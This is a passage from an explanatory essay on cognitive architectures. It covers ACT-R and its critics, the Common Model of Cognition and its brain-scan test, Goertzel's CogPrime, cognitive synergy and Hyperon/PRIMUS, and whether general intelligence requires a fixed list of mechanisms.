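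The psychologist Richard Young offered a partial answer. He and Andrew Howes had proposed asking how compliant a model is, meaning how far the modeller lets the architecture determine what happens. The architecture deserves most of the credit or blame for a result if the modeller adds only a little knowledge, but little if the modeller has to force the result with special rules. Young suggested that an architecture should do easily what people do easily, and struggle where people struggle. This is a much better test than asking whether it can compute anything computable, although nobody had yet worked out how to measure compliance exactly.

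Unlike Newell, James McClelland and three fellow connectionists argued for studying a few phenomena closely and learning from small errors. In 1981 McClelland and David Rumelhart had modelled why people recognise a letter more easily inside a word than by itself. The model fitted the data fairly well, but another psychologist showed that the exact pattern of its predictions was wrong. The error arose because the model added randomness only at the final step, when it chose a response. A version with random variation throughout gave the right pattern. McClelland's group suspected that Newell would have accepted the rough fit and moved on.

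They made a similar point about the past tense. Of the irregular English past-tense forms, 59% end in *d* or *t*, as "kept" does, so they partly follow the regular pattern. In a connectionist network, the connections that produce "liked" also help to produce "kept". In the ACT-R model, either the general rule or the memory of the exception produces the word, so the regular pattern cannot help to produce "kept". This is strong evidence that a model that fires one rule at a time leaves something out, and only a close look at one phenomenon would have revealed the omission.

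Anderson and Lebiere replied that many scattered data points constrain a theory more than a perfect fit to a few does, and that narrow models might never fit together. Newell had made the same argument, and it is a good one for anyone who wants a comprehensive theory. But a theory can roughly fit many tasks and still have the wrong basic mechanism, as the case of "kept" suggests.

The sharpest criticism came from Yingrui Yang and Selmer Bringsjord, who declared Newell's programme dead. They held that ACT-R could not represent nested beliefs, such as a mystery reader's belief that the villain believes that the detective believes something. Modellers could attach a separate theory of reasoning, they argued, but then it would be unclear whether the result was still ACT-R. Anderson and Lebiere answered, fairly, that Yang and Bringsjord had offered nothing close to a proof. The complaint about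 additions is harder to dismiss, and it applies equally to the memories that Soar's designers added after 1990.

### The Common Model of Cognition

Another way to judge whether a theory has all the necessary parts is to see whether independent theorists end up with the same ones. By one count, researchers have produced hundreds of cognitive architectures in forty years. In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom compared ACT-R, Soar and Sigma and described what the three architectures had in common. They called the result a "standard model of the mind", which is now known as the Common Model of Cognition.

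The Common Model of Cognition has five components: perception, action, working memory, declarative memory for facts and procedural memory for skills. Working memory holds whatever is currently active. Procedural memory responds to the contents of working memory, selects the next action and controls the flow of information between the other components. Conway-Smith and West (2023), in *System-1 and System-2 realized within the Common Model of Cognition*, estimate that each step takes about 50 milliseconds.

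Two ways of doing a task illustrate the Common Model. If procedural memory has the right rules for the situation, the person acts quickly and without considering anything else. If it does not, the rules have to fetch information from declarative memory and work with that, which takes more steps. In the Common Model, the same five components produce both fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, which psychologists often treat as two systems, so the two differ only in degree.

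The Common Model describes common ground rather than specifying a program. A production system is the simplest way to build its procedural memory, but not the only way. Ororbia and Kelly proposed building all five components from neural networks and holographic memory, which stores associations as patterns spread over long lists of numbers. Their plan keeps the Common Model's divisions but replaces nearly everything inside them. Researchers who accept the Common Model therefore agree on which parts a humanlike mind needs, but agree much less on how each part works.

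Conway-Smith and West call it a description of "most, if not all" of the architectures that can model the full range of human cognition. That is too generous, since no architecture has yet modelled the full range. The convergence is also less independent than it looks, because Rosenbloom worked on both Soar and Sigma, and Newell and Anderson spent years at the same university. A consensus also tends to include only what nobody disputes, so the shared parts may all be necessary for a humanlike mind but not sufficient.

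### The test against brain scans

In 2021, the psychologist Andrea Stocco and colleagues, including the three researchers who proposed the Common Model, tested it on brain scans of 200 people performing seven tasks from different areas of cognition. They assigned each component of the model to a brain region and used the model's diagram to predict which regions should influence which others. They then used a statistical method to estimate these influences from the rise and fall of activity in the scans.

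The researchers compared the Common Model with six other models of how the brain is organised. Three were hierarchies, in which information passes from level to level, and three were hub-and-spoke designs, in which one central region exchanges information with all the others. The Common Model accounted for the scans far better than all six, both on each task and on all the tasks together.

This is real evidence, because the model came from programs that simulate thinking and could easily have failed to match the brain. But the comparison shows only that it beat those six rivals, and an untested model may be better. The result also depended on the choice of regions. Most importantly, the test measured communication between components, not what happens inside them. Ororbia and Kelly's networks should produce much the same communication as ACT-R's rules, so the result cannot decide between them.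 The scans register changes over seconds, too slowly to reveal single steps of 50 milliseconds.

In 2003, Hongbin Wang and two colleagues objected that if all information in ACT-R passed through the production rules, which Anderson and Lebiere placed mainly in a brain region called the basal ganglia, damage there should destroy the mind completely. Such damage does not have this effect, and Anderson and Lebiere accepted that some modules must have direct connections that bypass the rules. Conway-Smith and West report that direct links between perception and action proved important for fitting the Common Model to the brain data.

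### Adding metacognition

Metacognition had no explicit place in the Common Model. Conway-Smith and West argue that the existing components can produce some of it. They describe a tired student at a conference who feels nervous about nodding off and fights to stay awake, and another who silently repeats the words "try to focus". Both control their own minds, but only the second uses an explicit instruction.

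Other cases are harder for an architecture such as ACT-R. Its rules respond to what is in the buffers, which do not contain a fact's activation. In the example above, the activation of −0.88 determines how long recall takes, but no rule can respond to it. The psychologist Lynne Reder argued that ACT-R therefore could not handle a class of judgments people make about their own memory, such as whether they truly remember an event or just know that it happened.

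In 2025 Laird, Lebiere, Rosenbloom and others proposed an extension that places explicit representations of a mind's own abilities and processes in working memory, where the existing machinery can reason about them as it does about anything else. For example, a system could represent the fact that it had failed to recall a name and decide to look it up. The extension adds very little to the architecture, which suits a model meant to have as few parts as possible. It also shows that the 2017 consensus was incomplete by its own standards, since metacognition is a well-known ability and is on Google DeepMind's list of ten faculties.

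### Why there is no common exam

Developers can compare language models on the same questions because every model takes in and produces text. Cognitive architectures have no equally good shared benchmark. One reason is that any test of an architecture also tests the content somebody wrote for it. Comparing two architectures fairly would require equally good content for both, and few people are expert in more than one architecture.

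Modellers cannot simply move a model from one architecture to another, either. In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) used older versions of ChatGPT to translate a simple counting program between the two architectures. In six attempts in each direction, about 70% of the first drafts contained syntax errors, which people had to help correct. Stronger language models would probably make fewer such errors, but the architectures would still differ. Soar creates a subgoal automatically when it reaches an impasse, while an ACT-R modeller has to write extra rules to keep track of the same situation. The original and translated models therefore do the same task by different steps, and a difference in their scores may reflect the translator's choices.

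The architectures also make different kinds of predictions. ACT-R predicts times in milliseconds, while researchers who compare Soar with people usually count its decisions. A benchmark of response times would favour ACT-R, and one of complex tasks in a simulated world would probably favour Soar.

In 1992 the AI researcher Steven Vere suggested avoiding some of these problems with a "Cognitive Decathlon", in which systems would earn points across many events. A system could win by doing better overall than other general systems, even if specialised programs beat it at every event. Anderson and Lebiere proposed their twelve criteria as the events. But they compared each theory's performance on a criterion only with its own performance on the others, so their rankings can't show which theory is best overall.

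### Newer proposals

MathPsych's *ACT-R Workshop* (2025), held in July 2025 as part of the International Conference on Cognitive Modeling, focused on the long-term future of unified theories, and one session covered how to validate them. Houpt and Larue (2025), in *Session 1*, proposed examining ACT-R's core assumptions with systems factorial technology, which uses response times to find out whether mental processes run one after another or at the same time.

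As a simplified example, suppose a task is done only when two processes have both finished, and each takes 200 milliseconds when it is easy and 300 when the experimenter makes it hard.

| Arrangement | Both easy | One hard | Both hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 400 ms | 500 ms | 600 ms |
| At the same time | 200 ms | 300 ms | 300 ms |

If the processes run in sequence, each difficulty adds 100 milliseconds. If they run side by side, the second difficulty adds nothing, because the person is already waiting for the slower process. The actual method uses the whole spread of response times, because human times vary. ACT-R specifies that its modules work in parallel but its rules fire in sequence, so such an experiment tests the architecture more directly than checking whether one particular model fits. This partly meets Tadepalli's objection, but the experiment still tests fidelity,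 not how much of the mind ACT-R covers.

Another session, with Anderson and Stocco on the panel, discussed the criteria for evaluating unified theories. Orr (2025), in *Session 2*, opened it with a talk on Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on psychological experiments. Newell's functional criteria can apply to a system like Centaur as well as to ACT-R, because they concern what a mind does. The Common Model's list of parts is harder to apply, because a language model has no obvious counterpart to each component.

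Serdiuk and Ritter (2026), in *Extending ACT-R to Better Support Individual Differences*, update Newell's account of what a unified theory still lacks, using ACT-R as the example instead of Soar. They outline a plan for adding capabilities over the next five to ten years, and expect the additions to make ACT-R harder to use unless modellers can switch them off. Being able to switch them off would be convenient, but it would weaken the theory. Newell wanted every mechanism to be tested against the data from every task, and a mechanism that modellers can switch off whenever it gets in the way would not be tested against most of that data.

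## What does Goertzel say a general intelligence must contain?

Soar's developers began with a few mechanisms and added others when those proved insufficient. Goertzel expected from the start that a general intelligence would need several kinds of memory, with a different learning process for each. His theory describes which kinds of memory and learning it needs and how they have to work together. He means the theory to apply to any mind, not only a human one.

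Goertzel does not claim that his theory is finished. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), a review of several decades of his own work, he wrote that nobody had yet produced a comprehensive theory that could guide the design of AGI as precisely as aerodynamics guides the design of aircraft. Engineers can calculate how much weight a wing will lift before building it, but nobody can calculate from a design for a mind how intelligent the finished system will be. Goertzel still thinks his theory is good enough to build on. He uses mathematics to connect his philosophy of mind to the engineering, and admits that there are gaps between the philosophy and the mathematics and between the mathematics and the engineering.

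### Minds as patterns

Goertzel calls his philosophy of mind patternism. It holds that a mind consists of patterns and works by recognising patterns in itself and the world. The most important are patterns in which actions achieve which goals in which situations. Goertzel (2012), in *CogPrime Overview*, defines a pattern as "representation as something simpler". A short computer program that draws a complicated picture is therefore a pattern in that picture.

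A pattern can be strong or weak. Its intensity is

*I* = (1 − *d*/*c*(*X*)) × (*c*(*X*) − *c*(*P*))/*c*(*X*)

where *X* is the picture, *P* is the program, *c* measures complexity, and *d* is the difference between what the program draws and the real picture. Suppose the picture takes 1,000 bits to store and a program of 100 bits draws it perfectly. The intensity is 1 × 900/1,000, or 0.9. If the drawing is wrong by 200 bits, the intensity falls to 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A program of 1,000 bits scores zero, because it is no simpler than the picture.

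Goertzel describes a mind as the set of patterns in an intelligent system and the patterns that arise between it and other systems it deals with. These patterns support one another. In his example, an agent that builds towers out of blocks partly forgets how to build the base. It can work this out again from what it knows about the middle, because the base has to hold the middle up.

A snowflake has strong patterns but no mind. Goertzel excludes such cases by requiring that the patterns belong to a lasting process that achieves goals. He also argues that patternism is useful because it makes designers ask how a system represents patterns and which ones it learns easily. But he concedes that they could ask much the same questions about "knowledge" or "information", and he says that understanding his design doesn't require patternism. Patternism is therefore better as an explanation of where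 his ideas came from than as an argument for them.

### Complex goals and limited resources

Goertzel defined intelligence in a 1991 book as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and later added "using limited resources". Legg and Hutter's measure, which adds up an agent's rewards across all computable environments, resembles this definition but sets no limit on resources.

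Limited computing power greatly affects what a mind has to contain. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe point out that with nearly infinite computing power, a very short program could be almost optimally intelligent. It would find the simplest accurate model of everything it had seen and choose the action with the greatest expected reward. This would take far too long on a real computer. Goertzel's several memories and processes are a way to get similar results on the computers people have.

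A system with limited resources will always be better at some things than at others. Goertzel and Monroe note that people are much smarter in three dimensions than they would be in seventeen. The parts a mind needs therefore depend on the world in which it has to succeed. Goertzel (2009) applies this reasoning in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, where he measures the simplicity of an idea by how easily agents with bodies can communicate it to one another. With some further assumptions about what they communicate, he concludes that such agents need separate but connected memories for facts, skills, experiences, goals and attention.

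If this is right, his list applies to minds that share a physical world with others like themselves. A system that operated alone and only predicted streams of numbers might need quite different kinds of memory, or just one kind.

Goertzel has since come to doubt that achieving goals is the essence of intelligence. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), he credits the change to David Weinbaum, who wrote a doctoral thesis on "open-ended intelligence". Weinbaum sees an intelligent system as one that organises itself, keeps itself in existence and tries to grow into something more, with goals appearing and disappearing along the way. Goertzel recognised this from his own life, where he often redefines or abandons a goal while pursuing it, and he concluded that general intelligence may be "multi-dimensional and somewhat nebulous". He may well be right, but without a precise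 definition it is hard to say what a comprehensive theory would have to cover.

### CogPrime's memories

Goertzel's most detailed design is CogPrime. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014), in *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2*, spend more than 500 pages on it. Goertzel does not present CogPrime as a model of the human brain, although he borrows heavily from psychology, or as the only route to AGI. It has six kinds of memory:

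| Memory | What it holds | Main process |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative | Facts and beliefs | Probabilistic logic |
| Procedural | How to do things | Evolutionary program learning |
| Episodic | Remembered and imagined events | Internal simulation |
| Sensory | Sights, sounds and movements | A layered neural network |
| Attentional | What is important now, and what may be later | Economic attention allocation |
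| Intentional | Goals | Logic and attention allocation together |

The logic component, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), gives each statement a probability and a measure of how much evidence supports it. An agent that plays with blocks might assign a probability of 0.9 to the statement that towers with wide bases stay up. It would hold this belief weakly after seeing ten towers and firmly after seeing a thousand.

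MOSES, the component for learning skills, stores a skill as a small program. It starts with a simple program, creates many variations, tests how well each one works, and builds a statistical model of what the best ones have in common. It uses this model to produce the next generation of programs. For easier skills, CogPrime uses hill climbing instead. Before the agent moves any blocks, it can run several procedures in an internal simulation and pick the one most likely to work.

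The attention component, ECAN, divides a limited amount of importance among the items in memory. Each item has a short-term importance, which affects how much processing time it gets, and a long-term importance, which affects whether the system keeps it. When the agent builds a tower, some of the tower's importance spreads to memories of earlier towers and of people who saw them. CogPrime stores goals as statements, so it can reason about them with PLN and divide attention among them with ECAN.

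All these processes work on one shared store, the Atomspace. It is a hypergraph, a network in which a single link can join more than two points. In a social network, for example, one link could join all the members of a family. Points and links in the Atomspace represent facts, goals, programs and steps of reasoning, and carry numbers for probability and importance.

The Atomspace can represent a concept such as "cat" as a single labelled point or as a pattern of activity spread across many points. Goertzel believes that a general intelligence with feasible resources needs both, but wrote in 2018 that most work on OpenCog had used single points.

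### How strong is the "must"?

In 2009 Goertzel proposed that general intelligences "must contain" different learning mechanisms for different kinds of memory. In 2017 Goertzel and Monroe were less strict, expecting many workable designs with some broad structures in common. Goertzel's fixed requirement is that different kinds of memory have processes that can help one another. He suggests PLN, MOSES and ECAN as ways to meet it.

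The *CogPrime Overview* argues for the design in fourteen claims. Goertzel holds that anyone who accepts them all should probably accept CogPrime as a viable approach. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be only about a 23% chance (0.9¹⁴) that all fourteen were true.

This calculation is too harsh, though, because many of the claims are only that a method is one good way to do a job. If MOSES turned out to be too slow, engineers could replace it with another way of learning programs. A few other claims go beyond what intelligence requires, such as that a system of this kind could behave more ethically than any human. The case depends mainly on the claims about memory and cooperation. Goertzel, Ke and colleagues describe it as a "qualitative argument" in *The cogprime architecture for embodied Artificial General Intelligence*, and it lacks the kind of calculations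 that aircraft engineers can make.

### Cognitive synergy

Reasoning and learning often fail because the possibilities multiply at every step, a problem AI researchers call combinatorial explosion. If 50 pieces of knowledge can extend a chain of reasoning at each step, there are 50 chains of one step, 2,500 of two steps, and more than 300 million of five.

Goertzel's central hypothesis is that a mind copes with combinatorial explosion through cognitive synergy, meaning that when one process gets stuck, another takes over its unfinished work. The second process searches differently, so it may not get stuck at the same point. It must be able to interpret the first one's partial results, and passing them on must not take too long, so it isn't enough to put several programs in one machine and choose the best answer.

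Goertzel (2018), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, sketches a case in which a system knows that Bob is nice and needs to work out whether he is helpful. With some details filled in, it could go like this:

1. PLN starts from "Bob is nice" and looks for a chain of statements that leads to "Bob is helpful". The Atomspace contains thousands of statements about Bob and about nice people, but none of them connects niceness directly to helpfulness.
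2. The number of possible chains explodes. The system estimates that no next step is likely to bring PLN closer to an answer, so PLN is stuck.
3. The system turns the problem into one that MOSES can work on, which is to find a short program that predicts from a person's other qualities whether that person is helpful.
4. MOSES starts with the rule "nice people are helpful" and tests it on people the system remembers. The rule is right for 45 of 50 nice people. Variations such as "nice people who are not in a hurry are helpful" do no better.
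5. The system turns the winning rule back into a logical statement with a probability of 0.9.
6. PLN resumes and needs only one more step to conclude that Bob is probably helpful.

PLN might eventually have found the answer by itself, so the benefit of using MOSES is the computing time saved. Suppose PLN alone would need 10,000 units of computing time. Translating the problem for MOSES takes 50, finding the rule takes 400, and translating it back takes 50, for a total of 500. Synergy requires savings this large in many cases, which is possible only if translation takes little computing time.

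The Atomspace is meant to make this easy. Logicians have shown that proofs and computer programs correspond closely enough for one to be turned into the other, a result known as the Curry–Howard correspondence. Because PLN and MOSES store their work in the same network, the system can in principle treat a piece of reasoning as a program, or the reverse.

Other processes in the design could help one another in similar ways. One groups similar things into new concepts, another blends existing concepts into new ones, and each can work on the other's output. ECAN can direct PLN to the most important statements when PLN has no other way to choose. PLN's conclusions then create new links along which ECAN can spread importance.

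Goertzel sees the same thing in people. Someone who is stuck on a problem may stop thinking about it, and the answer comes to mind later. On his account, the problem has moved from working memory to long-term memory, where other processes have solved it. Someone who cannot decide what to do may ask themselves what a friend would do, which applies their model of another person to their own problem. These explanations are plausible, but he offers them as hypotheses.

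### A measure of getting stuck

Goertzel's 2018 paper also tries to make synergy measurable. It starts with how confident a process can be of making progress. For each state that the process might bring about, the system multiplies four numbers between 0 and 1:

- how much that state would help to achieve the system's goals
- how much evidence there is for that judgment
- how likely the process is to reach the state with the resources available
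- how much evidence there is for that estimate

The process's confidence is the highest product it can get for any state, and its stuckness is 1 minus its confidence.

Suppose that, in Bob's case, knowing whether he is helpful has a value of 0.9, with an evidence score of 0.8. PLN has a 0.1 chance of finding out, with an evidence score of 0.5. If this is PLN's best option, its confidence is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.036, and its stuckness is 0.964. MOSES has a 0.8 chance, with an evidence score of 0.9, so its confidence is 0.518 and its stuckness is 0.482. The system should give the problem to MOSES because its stuckness is lower.

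The synergy between two processes is roughly the share of situations in which exactly one of them is stuck. Suppose that in 100 situations PLN alone is stuck in 30, MOSES alone in 25, both in 10 and neither in 35. Their synergy is 0.55. Two processes that always get stuck in the same situations would score zero. The full definition averages this over different degrees of stuckness, and Goertzel extends it to groups of three or more processes.

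This measure shows that two processes have different strengths, but not that either can use the other's partial results, which is the other half of the idea. A chess program and a spelling checker on the same computer would score well because each works where the other is useless, yet neither could help the other.

Goertzel conjectures that highly synergistic processes will work in different ways that the system can easily translate into one another. They must differ because processes that are too alike fail on the same problems, but they need something in common to continue each other's work. The idea is sensible, but he did not prove it. He called his arguments about synergy in CogPrime "hand-wavy" and said that the apparent synergy between grouping and blending concepts still needed systematic study.

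He and his colleagues had studied one pair of processes more closely, publishing a paper in 2014 on using attention to guide probabilistic logic and another in 2016 on using it to control combinatorial explosion. *ActPC-Geom* (2025), a design paper linked to Hyperon, still cites the 2016 paper. But synergy between two processes would not show that a whole set of them produces general intelligence.

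### Why most of a mind might do very little

If synergy matters this much, it may be very hard to predict how a general intelligence will perform from an unfinished version. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) imagine that human-level intelligence needs ten components. A system with all ten works, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can "hardly do anything at all". They stress that these numbers are only illustrative.

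They add the stronger assumption that, for any single task, someone could write a simpler program that does better than the six components. A component that has to cooperate with many others must be more flexible, and takes more work to build, than one that does a single job. They found this in their own work on OpenCog.

The two assumptions together would explain why researchers cannot agree on a test of partial progress toward AGI. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed one such test, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Some researchers think that only a system well on the way to AGI could do this, while others expect that engineers could build a special-purpose coffee-making robot. If Goertzel and Wigmore are right, a special-purpose program will beat a half-finished general intelligence on every such test. They therefore advise AGI developers not to worry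 too much about impressive intermediate results, because a partial AGI, like two-thirds of a human brain, may not be much use.

Readers of their post suggested ways around the problem. One proposed using many tests at once, so that a special-purpose program would fail most of them. Goertzel replied that the ranking would depend on how the tests were weighted. Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, wanted to see how a system had learned each skill as well as whether it had it. Goertzel answered that a programmer could build in the finished skill and have the system reveal it gradually. Both replies point to real difficulties, but they do not show that every test would fail.

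The comparison with the brain is weaker than it sounds, because a mind can lose an important part and still do a great deal. People who lose the ability to form new memories after a brain injury can often still talk, reason and use skills they learned earlier. Goertzel and Wigmore could reply that these people had all the parts while they were growing up, whereas a half-built machine never had them all.

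Large language models are also evidence against the broadest form of the argument. GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 across the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues assessed, so at least one approach to general ability has produced measurable partial results. Goertzel could still argue that a system built from many cooperating components would progress differently.

The larger problem is that the argument makes the theory hard to disprove early. An unfinished system would probably give poor results whether its design is right or wrong. Suppose someone gives the theory a 20% chance of being right, and expects years of weak results with a probability of 90% if it is right and 99% if it is wrong. After seeing weak results, they should lower their estimate only to about 18.5%. Supporters of any rival design with a different list of components could make the same argument, so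 it gives no reason to prefer CogPrime.

Still, the theory makes a claim that researchers could test before they finish the whole design. If processes really help one another, they should solve problems together that neither can solve alone. Suppose researchers ran PLN and MOSES on the same 100 problems and got these results:

| What runs | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PLN alone | 10 |
| MOSES alone | 15 |
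| Both, without sharing partial results | At most 25 |
| Both, sharing partial results | 60 |

The increase from 25 to 60 would be strong evidence for synergy. If sharing made no difference for this pair or any other, the theory would be hard to defend.

Goertzel and Monroe might object that such a test could fail even if the theory is true, because a highly synergetic set of ten processes may contain no highly synergetic set of five. But Goertzel's main illustrations, including the one about Bob, involve two processes helping each other. If synergy appears only when nearly all the processes are present, those illustrations are a poor guide to how it works.

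Goertzel still worked on measuring progress towards AGI. He co-wrote *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), a roadmap that adopts a practical goal for this purpose.

### From Webmind to OpenCog

In the early 1990s, Goertzel wrote programs that recognised patterns and organised themselves, but they produced nothing of practical use. He wondered whether they were simply too small, and saw the internet as a way to make them larger.

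Webmind (1997–2001) was a collection of software agents meant to run across many computers, but the technology of the time could not support it. Its successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine (2001–2008), kept the same philosophy but had a more centralised structure, closer to that of today's system. OpenCog followed in 2008 and became the main software for CogPrime.

These systems had commercial uses. Developers applied MOSES to financial prediction, genetics and marketing data, and combined PLN with language software to generate new biological hypotheses from summaries of medical research. These uses show that individual components work, but Goertzel classes the applications as narrow AI.

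The best-known demonstration of the general design was a virtual dog. In 2007 and 2008, a version of OpenCog controlled dogs in a virtual world. They learned new behaviours by imitation and reward, responded to commands and questions in English, and explored by themselves. Goertzel wrote that their intelligence was not closely comparable to that of real dogs. In 2009 and 2010, his team connected OpenCog to a small humanoid robot, the Nao, in a way he described as extremely simplistic. Separate software handled perception and movement, and OpenCog could not access its internal workings. He thought the two would need to share their internal workings for robust intelligence, as synergy requires.

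By 2011 the team was testing synergy in agents of this kind. Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues presented it in *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning* as a hypothesis about how skills and facts should support each other in animated characters and robots. The next project was a game world like Minecraft. For example, an agent would watch another character build steps to reach a high object, then use the idea in a different place. If it had no materials for steps, it would look for another method, such as asking someone tall for help. Goertzel pointed out that a specialised program could do such things fairly easily, but the aim was for a general system to learn them from experience, with little teaching.

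In 2012 OpenCog contained only part of the CogPrime design, and most of Goertzel's theory still described an unfinished system. For instance, OpenCog's software for producing English could handle only simple sentences, and the planned replacement was far from complete. The Soar program of 1990 also lacked important abilities, but people could run the architecture and compare it with human behaviour.

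Goertzel acknowledged in 2021 that the experiments on general intelligence he and his colleagues had run since Webmind aimed more at understanding the problem than at "impressive practical results". That is a legitimate research aim, but the experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the complete design would work.

### Hyperon and PRIMUS

Hyperon is a redesign of OpenCog, mostly written from scratch. Goertzel and colleagues said in 2023 that they wanted it to be easier to use and to run at a much larger scale. It keeps the Atomspace, but a link can now join other links as well as points, so the system can store statements about statements. Its new programming language, MeTTa, stores programs in the Atomspace, which should eventually allow Hyperon to inspect and rewrite its own code.

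The team did not expect a system centred on a large language model to reach human-level AGI, but they did not reject these models. Mindplex's *ELI5* (2025), a beginners' introduction that Goertzel helped to correct, explains that Hyperon should use language models extensively without letting them control the system. The models would be attached to the Atomspace alongside logic and the other components.

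Hyperon is meant to run a design now called PRIMUS, which grew out of CogPrime (also called PrimeAGI for a time). In *ActPC-Chem*, Goertzel (2024) described PRIMUS as large and complicated, with many aspects "only partially specified", and saw no single best place to start building it. Twelve years after the *CogPrime Overview*, the design was still too incomplete for anyone to check whether it contained everything general intelligence needs.

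Goertzel proposed starting with a small "cognitive kernel", a learning system that could control an agent by itself while developers attached the other parts one by one. The kernel consists of many small rules that transform data and one another. The system strengthens or weakens each rule according to how well it predicts events and earns rewards. He illustrates this with a thought experiment about a robot bug. When the bug's learned rules keep failing, the system uses logic to find out why, so here logic helps learning rather than the reverse. He calls the whole paper exploratory and speculative.

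A kernel that works by itself would also make the theory easier to test. Goertzel and Wigmore warned that partial systems might do almost nothing, but a kernel should be useful from the start and improve as developers add parts. If it did not improve, they would find out long before they finished the design.

In December 2025 Goertzel published a white paper on Hyperon and PRIMUS. MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025) reported that SingularityNET, where he is lead scientist, had released it. According to Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes*, PRIMUS runs two loops over the shared Atomspace. The goal-directed loop picks and uses methods to pursue the system's current aims. The ambient loop tidies up knowledge in the background and looks for patterns that may be useful later.

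The white paper describes two ways of adding neural networks. Developers can connect an existing network to the Atomspace from outside and let the other processes read some of its internal numbers, or they can store the network's numbers in the Atomspace itself, where logic and learning could work on them directly. The second way is closer to what Goertzel wanted for robots in 2012, but it is harder because the Atomspace has to do very large amounts of arithmetic quickly. The developers have built a new memory engine, MORK, to speed it up.

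The paper also describes pilot applications in games, social robotics, biology and mathematics. A pilot in biology may show that Hyperon is useful to biologists, but a more specialised program might have been just as useful. The games are a better test of Goertzel's theory, because an agent in a game has to perceive, plan, remember and learn at the same time. They include worlds like Minecraft, and in 2012 Goertzel's team was trying to teach OpenCog agents to build steps and shelters in a similar setting.

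## Must a general intelligence contain a long list of mechanisms?

Soar's list of mechanisms grew over time, and Goertzel's was long from the start. Other theorists think a few very general mechanisms could be enough. Rosenbloom attributes some of this disagreement to outlook. He thinks he and Hutter approach the mind as physicists would, looking for as few mechanisms as possible, while Goertzel tolerates many, as a biologist would. He places Laird and Anderson in between, because they prefer a short list but will lengthen it if doing so gains them something else.

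Rosenbloom's statement that comprehensive architectures "contain all of the mechanisms required to yield general intelligence" does not settle the dispute, because it has three possible readings.

### A definition, a shared list or a rule for theorists

The statement may be a definition, just as a complete tool kit is defined as one with every tool the job needs. If so, it is true whatever minds are like, and it leaves open whether they need three mechanisms or thirty. Only a claim about a particular design, such as "Soar is comprehensive", could turn out to be false. Rosenbloom uses the sentence as a definition, but he also judges that every existing architecture is not yet comprehensive, and he needs some idea of what belongs on the list to do that.

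A bolder reading is that every general intelligence, whether human, artificial or alien, has the same mechanisms. A single generally intelligent system that lacked one of them would refute this.

The statement can also be read as requiring theorists to name every mechanism. A mind could meet Rosenbloom's definition even if no one could name them all. In their introduction to a collection on the foundations of AGI, Wang and Goertzel describe AI researcher Kris Thórisson's proposal for systems that grow and revise their own architecture from "seeds" supplied by a designer. If such a system became generally intelligent, it would have all the mechanisms it needed, but its designer might not know what they were.

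Newell wanted a theory that specified the mechanisms of the mind precisely enough to run as a program. His unified theory did not require every possible mind to share those mechanisms, because it was about the human mind. He did make a claim about all intelligence in 1976, when, as *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) recalls, he and Simon proposed that a physical symbol system, a machine that manipulates symbols according to rules, has the "necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligent action. That claim names a single, very broad requirement rather than a long list of mechanisms.

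Goertzel also names his mechanisms, and he comes closer to believing in a shared list. He now accepts that many designs could work, but still holds that an AGI needs cognitive synergy. In the same collection, he and several colleagues argue that AGI designs that look different are compatible underneath and differ mostly in which parts of cognition they emphasise. But the collection includes a design by Itamar Arel with just two modules, one for perception and one for action, which learn together from rewards.

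### Sufficient sets and necessary parts

A set of parts can be enough to do a job even though none of them is needed in every design that does it. A pendulum clock keeps time with a falling weight, a pendulum and a toothed wheel that lets the weight drop a little with each swing. It needs all three, but a quartz watch keeps better time without any of them.

Each part is therefore necessary for a pendulum clock but not for clocks in general. All clocks share two functional requirements, something that repeats at a steady rate and something that counts the repetitions.

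The same caution applies to experiments on minds. If engineers remove Soar's episodic memory and Soar can no longer answer questions about its past, they have shown that Soar needs this mechanism to answer them, but not that every intelligence does. Likewise, a brain injury that destroys an ability is evidence only about how people produce that ability.

A system can also learn an ability, such as memory for past events, or rely on an outside tool for it, instead of having a built-in mechanism. A learned ability is part of the variable content.

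### Three robots and a spare key

Suppose that on Monday a household robot sees Ana put her spare key in the left-hand drawer of a hall cupboard with two identical drawers. On Thursday she asks for the key. Engineers could have designed the robot in any of these ways:

- **A built-in mechanism.** Like Soar, the robot automatically stores a snapshot of every moment. On Thursday it retrieves the latest snapshot that includes the key. This works even for events that nobody expected to matter.
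- **Learned content.** The robot has no store of events. It is a neural network that carries a fixed number of values from one moment to the next. After training on thousands of fetching tasks, those values keep track of where people put things. The robot knows the drawer, but it may have kept nothing about what Ana was wearing.
- **An outside tool.** The robot writes a line in a text file whenever somebody puts something away, and it searches the file when somebody asks. Anyone who deletes the file also deletes the memory.

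All three robots can bring Ana the key, so this task does not require a built-in memory for events. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about what the robots do have in common. It considers an agent that reaches the same situation in two worlds where the best actions differ, and that cannot see which world it is in. If the agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory must differ between them.

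In Ana's hall, she uses the left drawer in one world and the right drawer in the other. Opening the correct drawer scores 1 and opening the other scores 0. Suppose the robot always reaches the cupboard, there is no penalty for delay, and its average score in each world is at most 0.1 below the best possible. It must then open the left drawer at least 90% of the time in the first world and at most 10% of the time in the second. The cupboard looks the same in both, so only the robot's memory can cause the difference. On a scale from 0 (the same memories in both worlds) to 1 (no overlap), the memories must differ by at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8.

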